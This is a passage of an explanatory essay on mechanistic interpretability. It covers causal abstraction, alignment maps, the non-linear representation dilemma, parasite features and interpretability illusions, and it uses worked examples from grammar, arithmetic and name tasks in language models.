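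Futrell and Mahowald criticize a common argument that models trained on strings of words can only learn statistics about strings. They attribute it to Bolhuis and colleagues, who called language models "useless for linguistics" because the models analyse strings, whereas human language depends on a mental system that builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald reply that people learn language from sound, yet nobody concludes that people can only represent sounds. They add that a system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical, as some formal grammars are. Their reply shows that language models could learn hierarchical structure, but not that they do.

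In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to turn statements into questions had learned a rule based on word order instead of one based on the sentence's syntactic tree. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained models on the same data with a more realistic objective, and those models learned the tree-based rule. Training data alone therefore doesn't determine which kind of rule a model will learn.

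Murphy and colleagues maintain that models pick up statistical regularities but miss fundamental principles of linguistic structure. In one of their tests, "glart" means both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing, and the model has to judge whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald reply that many people would fail this test too, and report that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer. Neither result is much evidence about syntax in the activations, because a model might use quite different processes to judge a puzzle about grammar and to write an ordinary sentence. The linguists Rawski and Heinz object instead that this whole approach would reduce linguistics to a branch of psychology. Even if they were right, models could still contain syntactic structure.

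Resnik, and separately Nair and Phillips, accept that language models behave impressively but raise a doubt that is harder to answer, which is that matching human behaviour doesn't show that a model uses the same algorithm as a human. Two systems can use different methods to choose "are" after "The keys next to the counter", just as the two pupils use different methods to multiply. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the differences matter, and treat models as a source of hypotheses about the brain, not as replacements for a theory of it. Their claim about what the models themselves represent depends more on the experiments that intervene on activations. How strongly those experiments support the claim depends on how freely a researcher may re-describe the activations before intervening.

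## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

Researchers usually intervene on a network's activations to test whether the network reaches its answers by running a particular algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to run an algorithm. We treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, one detailed and one simple, and check whether changing part of the network has the same effect as changing the matching part of the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose this as an account of implementation for any system, including brains. They see it as a more exact version of Chalmers's idea that a system must mirror the causal structure of the computation it runs.

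### Causal models and swapped values

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from the values of other variables. To run the model, we set the inputs and work out the remaining values in order.

Geiger and colleagues use a test that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if the pictures match within both pairs or differ within both pairs, and "no" otherwise. Two diamonds followed by two smiling faces should get a "yes", and so should a diamond and a square followed by a smile and a frown. Two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown should get a "no". Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Some researchers have argued that the task requires a mind that manipulates symbols.

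An obvious algorithm has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4. The output is "yes" if B1 equals B2.

An intervention overrides one of the rules. For example, we could hold B2 at 1 whatever A3 and A4 are. With neural networks, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which replace a variable's value on one input (the base) with its value on another (the source). If the base is 1, 0, 1, 1, then B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, so the answer is "no". If the source is 1, 1, 0, 1, then B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so the answer is again "no". If we run the algorithm on the base but give B2 its value from the source, both variables are 0 and the answer is "yes". A system that passes this test can't be repeating the answer to either input, since both answers were "no".

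### A network with hand-picked weights

Geiger and colleagues describe a small neural network that implements the algorithm. It has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. Every unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and replaces a negative total with 0. With the weights they chose, the four units of the first layer compute

*x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁, *x*₃ − *x*₄ and *x*₄ − *x*₃.

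If the two inputs in a pair are equal, both of that pair's units are 0, and otherwise one is positive. Let *p* be the sum of the first two units and *q* the sum of the last two. The second layer computes *p* − *q*, *q* − *p*, *p* and *q*, and the output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others. An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The paper prints the last two weights without their minus signs, which must be a misprint, because the network would then output "no" when both pairs differ.

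We match the algorithm with the network by assigning the first two units of the first layer to B1 and the last two to B2. Each variable is 1 when its two units are equal. We give B2 its value from the source by copying the last two units from the source run into the base run.

| | Base: 1, 0, 1, 1 | Source: 1, 1, 0, 1 | Base, with B2's units from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
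| Second layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | no | no | yes |

In the last column, the output unit's total is −1.98, which becomes 0, so the network's answer is "yes", as the algorithm predicts. The prediction holds for all 256 combinations of base and source because everything after the first layer depends only on *p* and *q*.

This relation is called constructive abstraction. Each variable in the algorithm has its own set of units, with no overlap between sets, and matching interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects. Some units, such as those in the second layer here, may belong to no variable. This requirement is close to Chalmers's demand that each component have a separate region. It also includes the counterfactual condition, since a swap tests what would have happened if one part had been different and the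 rest the same. The two stopwatches that seemed to form a two-bit counter would fail this test too.

### Why trained networks need an alignment map

A network that learns its weights from data tends to spread information about several things over the same units. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds, notes that people often can't interpret the individual numbers in an activation vector. Researchers therefore first re-describe the vector with an invertible function called an alignment map.

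Suppose a layer has two units, *u* = B1 − B2 and *v* = B1 + B2. On our base, where B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, the units are −1 and 1. On the source, where B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, they are 1 and 1. If we copy *v* from the source to the base, nothing changes. If we copy *u*, the units become 1 and 1, which changes B1 as well as B2. So neither unit holds B2 by itself. But we can recover B1 as (*u* + *v*)/2 and B2 as (*v* − *u*)/2. The base is then (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). We replace the base's second number with the source's, which gives (0, 0), and convert back to unit values of 0 and 0. Apart from a change of scale, this alignment map rotates the layer by 45 degrees.

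Real cases can be almost as simple. Geiger and other colleagues had earlier trained a network on the equality task. They couldn't match the algorithm's variables to sets of units until they rotated the layer's coordinates. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the rotation until swapping values in the rotated coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm would give. The share of new swaps that produce the right output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

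Geiger and colleagues include the alignment map in their definition of implementation. A system implements a computation if some map from a suitable class re-describes the system so that the computation is a constructive abstraction of the new description. They call this "abstraction under translation" and leave open which class of maps is suitable.

One of the paper's examples shows how much depends on the class of maps allowed. A circuit has two internal parts. D1 compares the first pair of inputs, but nothing else in the circuit uses the result. D2 computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D2. No part of the circuit compares just the second pair. But B2, the algorithm's result for that comparison, is 1 exactly when D1 equals D2, so a map can recover it by keeping D1 and replacing D2 with 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not.

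On our base, D1 and D2 are both 0, which the map turns into B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. On the source, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0. We replace the base's B2 with the source's, which gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, and convert back. D1 is then 0 and D2 is 1, and the output is "yes", which matches the algorithm. But the comparison between B1 and B2 took place when we converted back, and the circuit only copied the result.

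### The theorem and its five assumptions

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if alignment maps are unrestricted, any network implements any algorithm under some map, provided that the network and algorithm meet five assumptions (Theorem 1).

1. We could list all possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts, and of images made of finitely many pixels.
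2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses any information about the input.
3. From every layer, the network can still reach every possible output. For each output, there are activations that would make the network choose it without a tie.
4. The network is big enough. Each of the algorithm's variables gets a number of its own in some layer's new description, in an order that fits the algorithm, and every layer has at least one number to spare.
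5. The network solves the task, which means that it gives the same output as the algorithm on every input.

The theorem covers only interventions that swap in a value that some input produces, perhaps with other swaps already in place. Researchers who use the method work under the same restriction.

Sutter and colleagues defend each assumption. They prove that, ignoring rounding error, a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) almost certainly meets the second assumption before training, when its weights are random. In small trained networks, they compared the activations for 1,280,000 inputs and found no two alike. The third assumption can fail for a language model in principle, because the model may never be able to rank some words as most likely, but it seems to hold in practice.

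### How the proof works

The equality task has sixteen inputs. We number them by reading each as a binary number, so the base 1, 0, 1, 1 is number 11 and the source 1, 1, 0, 1 is number 13. We can choose any layer of any network that solves the task. For simplicity, we use an algorithm whose only internal variable is B2. The new description of the layer assigns one number to B2 and leaves another spare.

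The alignment map turns the activations for input 11 into (11, 11), those for input 13 into (13, 13), and so on. Each number then identifies the whole input. We read off B2 by looking up the first number in a table that lists 1 for input 11 and 0 for input 13.

Now we swap B2. The base becomes (13, 11), a combination that no input produces. Nothing so far determines which activations go with this combination, so we can choose them. The algorithm's answer for this swap is "yes", so we pick activations that no input produces, that we haven't already used, and from which the rest of the network gives "yes". We do the same for the other 239 mixed combinations. Every swap then gives the predicted output, and the map is still invertible because no two combinations have the same activations.

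The general proof repeats this layer by layer, with real numbers as labels. There are always enough labels, because if we can list the inputs, we can also list the swaps, but there are too many real numbers to list. There are always enough activations too, because a network's output changes continuously, so any activations close enough to ones that clearly give "yes" also give "yes".

Whoever builds the map, not the network, works out that (13, 11) should lead to "yes", by running the algorithm on each of the 240 combinations and writing the results into the map. The map for the circuit that copied its answer did one step of the algorithm, but the map in the proof does all the steps that a swap is supposed to test.

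### What the theorem makes trivial

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* says in its abstract that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the theorem's fifth assumption requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every output. For example, the theorem doesn't let us map a sorting algorithm onto a network that multiplies. It does make claims about a network's internal organization trivial, because if two algorithms solve a task in different ways, every network that solves the task and meets the other assumptions implements both.

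Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, and note that Sutter and colleagues don't connect it with the philosophical debate. Neither group says which of the older arguments the theorem most resembles. It seems closest to Putnam's result for systems with inputs, that any system with a given input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. But Putnam considered a single run of an automaton whose states have no parts, while the theorem covers every input and algorithms with several variables, which we can swap one at a time.

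The second assumption also has a counterpart that neither paper mentions, Chalmers's input memory, which records every input so far. If different inputs always produce different activations, each layer of the network is already an input memory, so the network doesn't need a separate record, such as an attached strip of paper.

Chalmers responded to the input memory by requiring a separate region for each component. An alignment map gets around this requirement because each number in the new description may depend on every unit in the layer. He had also found that records copied between regions would soon become too large to fit in the universe. The proof avoids this problem too, because a real number has infinitely many digits and can hold a record of any length. Activations in an actual computer have a limited number of digits, so on this point the proof applies only to idealized networks.

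The new result is in one way harder to dismiss than the old ones, because the altered activations in a network do change its output. Requiring a system's states to affect its output would therefore exclude the box with the painted zero but not the network. This is why Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept abstraction under translation as a definition of implementation, whatever class of maps we allow. It guarantees that we can control the network through the algorithm, changing one variable and leaving the others as they were. They are right about the control, but a map built in this way must already contain the result of every swap, so we couldn't learn anything new about the network from it.

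### Two algorithms for one trained network

A map that exists mathematically might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues searched for three kinds of map. The simplest matches each variable directly with a set of units. The second rotates the space of activations. The most flexible is a reversible neural network, which can stretch and bend that space but never sends two points to the same place.

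Their most telling experiment uses networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task involves three pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm, the paired method, first checks whether the left and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then whether either check succeeded. Another, the split method, checks the middle pair separately from the two outer ones and then combines the results. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the paired method's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the split method's. Both networks solved the task almost perfectly.

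| Method the network learned | Accuracy for that method, rotation | Accuracy for the other method, rotation | Accuracy for the other method, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| paired | perfect | about 75% | almost perfect |
| split | perfect | about 65% | perfect |

The researchers could tell which algorithm each network had learned when they used a rotation, but not when they used the flexible map. The theorem would lead us to expect this result, because these networks match both algorithms in output, which is the situation it describes.

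The equality task gave a similar result. Each item is a list of four numbers, and the network has three layers of sixteen units. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that B1 and B2 were easier to find in earlier layers. With the flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer indicated where the variables are.

### Networks that cannot do the task

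Sutter and colleagues went beyond their theorem by testing networks that don't solve the task. On the equality task, an untrained network with random weights reached over 80% accuracy with the most complex map in the best of five attempts, compared with about 50% for guessing.

They also used a language task. In one example, a model reads that two friends, Juana and Kristi, came across a mango in a bar. The next sentence begins "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The four models they used came from Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can download at many stages of training. They have between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

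Only the two larger of the four models learned the task, but with a flexible map the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of all four sizes. After training, it still aligned with the two smaller models, though less accurately than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that training had concentrated the smaller models' activations in a few directions, which made it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

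A model that gets the names wrong can still match an algorithm that gets them right, because the accuracy counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, the model gives its usual wrong answers. In a swap, the altered activations pass back through the map, which can send them to activations that make the model output the right name. The map has learned the task, and the model only has to be able to output either name.

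They tracked the alignment for the largest of the four models during training. The model began to improve at the task around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | How the alignment changed during training |
|---|---|
| flexible, 8 layers | nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| flexible, 4 layers | similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| flexible, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
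| rotation | improved along with the model, and nearly perfect only at the end |

So the search can detect that training reduces the complexity of the map we need. This is a little like the result for probes, where syntax trees were easier to find in trained layers than in random ones. If researchers report only that some flexible map reached 99% accuracy, they leave out how complex the map had to be, which is the information that distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one.

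### The algorithm that stayed near 50%

None of the maps tested matched the trained network to one algorithm for the equality task. That algorithm stores a copy of the first item as its internal variable and does all the comparing in a single later step. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, even with the flexible map, although the network solves the task.

This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues investigated. When they trained the flexible map on only 1,000 swaps, it reached over 99% accuracy on those swaps. With the usual 1,280,000, it never got above 55%, even on the swaps used to train it. The map could memorize a small number of cases but wasn't powerful enough to fit them all. The network still had the information about the first item, but in a form that was hard to use. In its third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the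 same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.09 for inputs with different answers. To copy the first item from one run to another, a map has to distinguish between activations that are nearly identical.

Geiger and colleagues conclude from the experiments that the required maps are strikingly hard to find. That is true for this algorithm, but the same kind of map succeeded easily with the two other algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the equality task.

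A map found by searching can also turn out to work only for inputs like those used to find it. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When Sutter and colleagues also tested on new names, they found no map, however complex, that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the flexible map was still perfect and the rotation did reasonably well. The theorem guarantees that a map fitting every input exists, but constructing it requires knowing how the network and the algorithm behave on all of those inputs. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a search using a sample would find that map.

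### Trading complexity against accuracy

Researchers could avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. The theorem doesn't apply to these, because a linear map can't send 240 combinations to any 240 places we choose. But this restriction needs a justification, and the usual one is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each piece of information along directions in activation space. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a search limited to rotations will miss it.

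The hypothesis has known exceptions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the direction of a vector stored the symbol while its length stored the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored this way in a large language model. If we allow only linear maps, we may overlook an algorithm that the network really runs, but if we allow any map, we can find any algorithm that gives the right answers. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled limit between the two.

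The same dispute arose over how powerful a probe should be allowed to be. Researchers tried measuring how much a probe could memorize, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but never agreed on a solution. Millhouse's simplicity criterion for interpreting physical systems resembles the second idea. It would heavily penalize a map that lists the right result for every swap.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) introduces a stricter definition of abstraction, which requires each step of the algorithm, and not just each intervention, to correspond to some arrangement of the detailed model's own mechanisms. By itself, this requirement wouldn't exclude the circuit that works out its answer in one step and copies it. Once we have re-described that circuit with the alignment map, it is identical to the algorithm, so it meets any condition we could impose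 on the steps. To exclude it, the condition would have to apply before the map or limit the map itself.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) have a more modest goal. They test whether two networks work in the same way, without identifying what that way is, because they hold that aligning a network with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network runs it. They produce variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check whether variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks. They built networks that check a list of numbers, some by one of four sorting methods and others by counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of sorting networks, including pairs that used the same method, averaged 0.43, while pairs of one sorting and one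 counting network averaged 0.01. These results are encouraging for networks whose methods we know. But Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear map turns one set of activations into the other, so they too have to assume that linear maps are the right ones to use.

The Pythia experiments give some support to that assumption, since the accuracy of rotations rose as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map did equally well at every stage. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but they can't turn the intuition into an argument. They also noticed that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can supply part of the answer. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) note that choosing a class of maps reflects assumptions about how networks encode information.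 *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* had already asked what we can learn about such assumptions from methods that rely on them.

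## False positives in grammar experiments, and generalization as a further test

Linear alignment maps can't bend the space of activations, so the proof that almost any network can be matched with almost any algorithm doesn't apply to them. But *Parasite Features*, which Sutter and colleagues published in November 2026, shows that linear maps can still make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use.

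### A neuron that does nothing

A competent model of English writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Suppose someone proposes that the verb depends instead on the subject's gender, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are". No competent model follows this rule, so a good test should reject it.

Sutter and colleagues imagine copying a normal model and adding one neuron to one of its layers. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. The same layer already has a direction that influences whether the next verb is singular or plural. For illustration, suppose the value along this direction is −0.5 for both of our sentences, and that any positive value produces a plural verb.

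We now describe these two numbers by their sum and difference. Apart from a change of scale, this alignment map is a rotation by 45 degrees. We treat the sum as the variable for gender and copy its value from the run on the sentence about the woman into the run on the sentence about the man.

| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Sum | Number minus gender | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: the man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | is |
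| Source: the woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | is |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The verb changes to "are", as the gender rule predicts. Copying only the gender neuron would change nothing, because no other part of the model uses it, and neither would copying only the number direction, because both subjects are singular. The swap changes the verb because the map turns a difference in gender into a change in number when we convert back.

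A parasite feature combines two directions in this way. The discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, and the steering direction changes the output, but the two are unrelated when the model runs normally. Real models don't have added neurons, but they often have directions that record a property the current task doesn't need. The gender neuron is like the strip of paper attached to the box with the painted zero. The strip recorded every number but didn't affect the display.

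The swap also hides a simpler problem with the gender rule. Without any swap, the rule predicts "are" after "The woman next to the counter", but the model writes "is", so checking the model's ordinary output is enough to reject the rule.

### Why rotations don't solve the problem

Swapping one coordinate after a linear re-description always has the same form:

*h*′ = *h*ᵦ + [*r* · (*h*ₛ − *h*ᵦ)] *w*

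Here *h*ᵦ and *h*ₛ are the activations on the base and the source, and *h*′ is the result. We measure how far the source differs from the base along a direction *r*, then add that amount to the base along a direction *w*. With a general linear map we can choose *r* and *w* almost independently, so we can read gender and write number, as strongly as we like. A rotation forces *r* and *w* to be the same, so it has to use a single direction between gender and number, as in the table, where only half of the difference in gender turned into a change in number. If the base's value along the number direction had been −1, the swap would have moved it only to 0.

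Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can join a discriminative direction to a steering direction if inputs that share the property lie close enough together. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. The main one is that the gap between inputs along the discriminative direction must be large compared with the range of values along the steering direction.

Their proofs also depend on an unlisted condition, that the network's ordinary answers already agree with the algorithm's. When the base and the source share the property, the swap leaves the network's answer unchanged, so it is correct only if it was correct before the swap. The gender rule doesn't meet this condition, but an algorithm for a task that the network solves would.

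### Agreement and addition in trained models

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used rotations and a slightly more flexible class of maps they call rotation+linear. A rotation+linear map rotates the activations and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates.

They first tested the gender rule on a Pythia model with one billion parameters, using 400 pairs of sentences to find the map and 50 new pairs to test it. The rotation+linear maps gave gender a strong influence over the verb in many layers, while rotations had a weaker and less consistent effect. Two other models gave different results. The scores below show, on a logarithmic scale, how much the swap favoured the predicted verb over the other.

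| Model | Best score with a rotation | Best score with rotation+linear |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |

A score of 2.83 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 17, though the predicted verb may still have been the less likely of the two. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map, so limiting the search to rotations wouldn't have avoided the false positive. For comparison, a rotation+linear map for real agreement in number scored 4.3 in the Pythia model.

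To see how the false map worked in Pythia, the researchers moved test sentences to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates. The sentences separated by gender along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the perpendicular diagonal. In the map for real agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so a false match for it does little harm. A false match in the second task, adding two-digit numbers, could mislead a researcher. Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of these problems correctly. A plausible algorithm for them adds the ones digits, records whether to carry a 1, and then adds the tens digits. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 requires a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If the model has a variable for the carry, copying that variable's value from the second problem into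 the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81.

Rotations failed to produce this effect reliably, but a rotation+linear map succeeded on test problems that the researchers had kept aside. Two controls suggest that the success was spurious:

- **Removing the plane:** Without the two coordinates that the map uses, the model still added correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with 99.1% normally and an average of 99.12% when the researchers removed random planes.
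- **Changing the rule:** The researchers trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every one of these maps was at least 96.6% accurate. With the number 7, for example, copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 gives 84.

Carrying a 1 never changes a sum by 7, so the map must be supplying the connection between the carry and the answer. The first control is weaker, because models can sometimes compensate for a removed part. Llama may also represent the carry in a non-linear way that neither class of map can find.

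A third experiment shows that testing a swap on new words isn't always enough to expose a parasite feature. The researchers gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the sentiment. They found a map that made the answer depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment. It made the predicted answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer, even on nouns and adjectives they hadn't used to find the map.

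Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm's predictions under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses the algorithm's variables. They don't recommend giving up flexible maps, since some variables may need them. They have no general definition of when two directions are unrelated, but they offer conditions they think are enough. One is that the directions track properties with no causal connection in the training data, such as a subject's gender and number.

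### The dispute over interpretability illusions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described a similar false positive. They started with a tiny network that copies its input to its output. Its first and third hidden units hold the input, and its second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is therefore disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but never does.

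The hidden units are 3, 0 and 3 on the input 3, and 5, 0 and 5 on the input 5. Suppose we copy the sum of the first two units from the second run into the first, and keep their difference at 3. The units become 4, 1 and 3, and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The first two units then appear to carry the input to the output, although neither does in normal use.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task resembles the earlier one with Juana and Kristi. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands something over, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier researchers had identified the parts of the model that do this and found that one layer did not contribute significantly. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that records which name came first, both in that layer and in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its results.

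| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| the whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| the direction found in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| that direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| that direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

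Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the model's average preference for the right name, but swapping a single direction within the layer removed nearly half of it. Removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues accept that it faithfully represents the position of the names.

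Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

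The tiny network supports the reply. Makelov and colleagues note that if we rotate its hidden layer, the suspicious direction takes over the role of the faithful one, so the distinction is artificial. They add that in a real model, the same rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as a layer and the residual stream. That is a good reason to treat GPT-2 Small differently, but the distinction then depends on which boundaries within a network we take seriously.

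The gender rule is a clearer false positive because it doesn't depend on those boundaries. Replacing "man" with "woman" leaves the verb singular no matter how we re-describe the layer. Sutter and colleagues regard the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features, in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output.

### Which re-descriptions keep variables separate

The false map for gender mixes two variables that are separate in the model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, October 2026) proves which re-descriptions are guaranteed to avoid this kind of damage. The question comes from work on identifiability, the study of how far data and training determine the variables that a network learns. In some settings, training determines which block of numbers stores a concept but not how the numbers are arranged within the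 block.

They show that this leftover freedom is harmless. If we re-describe each block with any invertible function and then rearrange the coordinates, every causal abstraction built on those blocks still holds, provided we keep track of which block goes with which concept. Any other re-description breaks at least one such abstraction, though it may preserve others.

Their simplest example has two variables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, each 0 or 1. We replace *X*₁ with *Y*₁, which is 1 if exactly one of *X*₁ and *X*₂ is 1 and 0 otherwise, and keep *X*₂ as *Y*₂. Setting *X*₁ to 0 fixes the value of one variable in the old description, but in the new one it means copying *Y*₂ into *Y*₁, so *Y*₁ is 0 in some cases and 1 in others. We also need both new variables to recover *X*₁, so *X*₁ no longer has a block of its own.

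This result would count against the gender map if we already knew that gender and number were separate blocks in the model. But the theorem takes the blocks, the algorithm and the matching between them as given, so we can't use it to find out which blocks a trained network has. The accompanying experiment is also small. The researchers trained ten networks on artificial data, kept the four that reconstructed the data well, and transferred edits to them from a reference network. The edits had nearly the intended effects, with normalized errors of at most 0.012.

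### Prediction as the test of an explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept that the conditions for implementing an algorithm are easy to meet, and look for the missing constraint in what we want from an explanation. They think a map that lets us control a network through the algorithm would be enough if we wanted to explain only what that network does on a fixed list of inputs at one moment. But we nearly always want to know, from a small sample of what a system does, how it will handle other inputs or how it will behave after further learning.

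Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation when the pictures are of shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the internal state that we took to represent sameness represents, at best, sameness within a narrower range of items.

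If a map doesn't reflect how a network works, we have little reason to expect it to generalize. For the map to work on new inputs, the network has to turn them into the same internal values as familiar ones, and a variable that exists only because somebody built a complicated map may not have the right value on an input the builder never considered.

The evidence that Geiger and colleagues cite comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Huang's team tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly after they changed its prompts in a way that made the model less accurate. One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, starts from a variable that researchers have already located in the model by swapping values.

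In the task with Mary and John, the variable records whether the correct name came first or second. To predict whether the model is right about a new sentence, the method copies this variable's value from the new sentence into runs on familiar sentences that the model gets right. If those runs then give the names that the algorithm predicts, the new sentence has produced a normal value, and the model's answer is probably correct. Otherwise, it is probably wrong.

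The table compares this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the method ranks every correct answer above every wrong one.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
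| is a price within a range; new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| which name comes next; names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| recalling facts; different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| multiple-choice questions; added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes tested. In the price task, testing only on familiar prompts would have favored the probe, which scored 0.96 to counterfactual simulation's 0.91. With the new currency format, the probe dropped to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.86.

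These results support the view that the variables a model uses are a better guide to its behaviour than information that is merely present in its activations. We can't tell from these results which maps to allow, because Huang and colleagues used only linear ones. Huang and colleagues also started with algorithms that other researchers had proposed and checked, and they didn't test what happens after further learning.

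They also found that high interchange intervention accuracy doesn't guarantee good predictions. Swapping some early-layer features had strong effects, but those features were poor predictors of correct answers under new conditions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features whether or not it answers correctly. The false carry feature in Llama may be similar, since the direction that separates problems with a carry from those without one could be present even when the sum is wrong. Applying their method to parasite features would help test both proposals.

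### Does this answer the triviality argument?

For a scientist studying a network, testing a map on new cases answers most of Putnam's objection. Once somebody has chosen a map and said what it should predict, such as answers about prices in Turkish lira, the map can fail, unlike Putnam's mapping for the rock. The test is worthwhile only if the map comes first, because someone who had already seen any finite set of new results could build a flexible map that fits those too. Copeland's demand for "honest" labellings was also meant to rule out maps built after the fact.

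Our aims still affect the result. An engineer who only wants to control a network on a fixed list of inputs has no reason to prefer a rotation to the elaborate map in the proof. We also have to decide what counts as a new case of the same task. Agreement in long sentences is surely the same task as agreement in short ones, but agreement between invented words is less clear. Including fewer cases lets more algorithms pass. Geiger and colleagues accept this dependence, and expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

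The remaining problem is much milder than Putnam's. People choose what to predict, but the system's behavior determines whether the prediction is correct. Two algorithms may still predict equally well, like the two readings of Shagrir's gate with three voltage levels, and testing generalization won't distinguish them.

### Does the network represent grammatical number?

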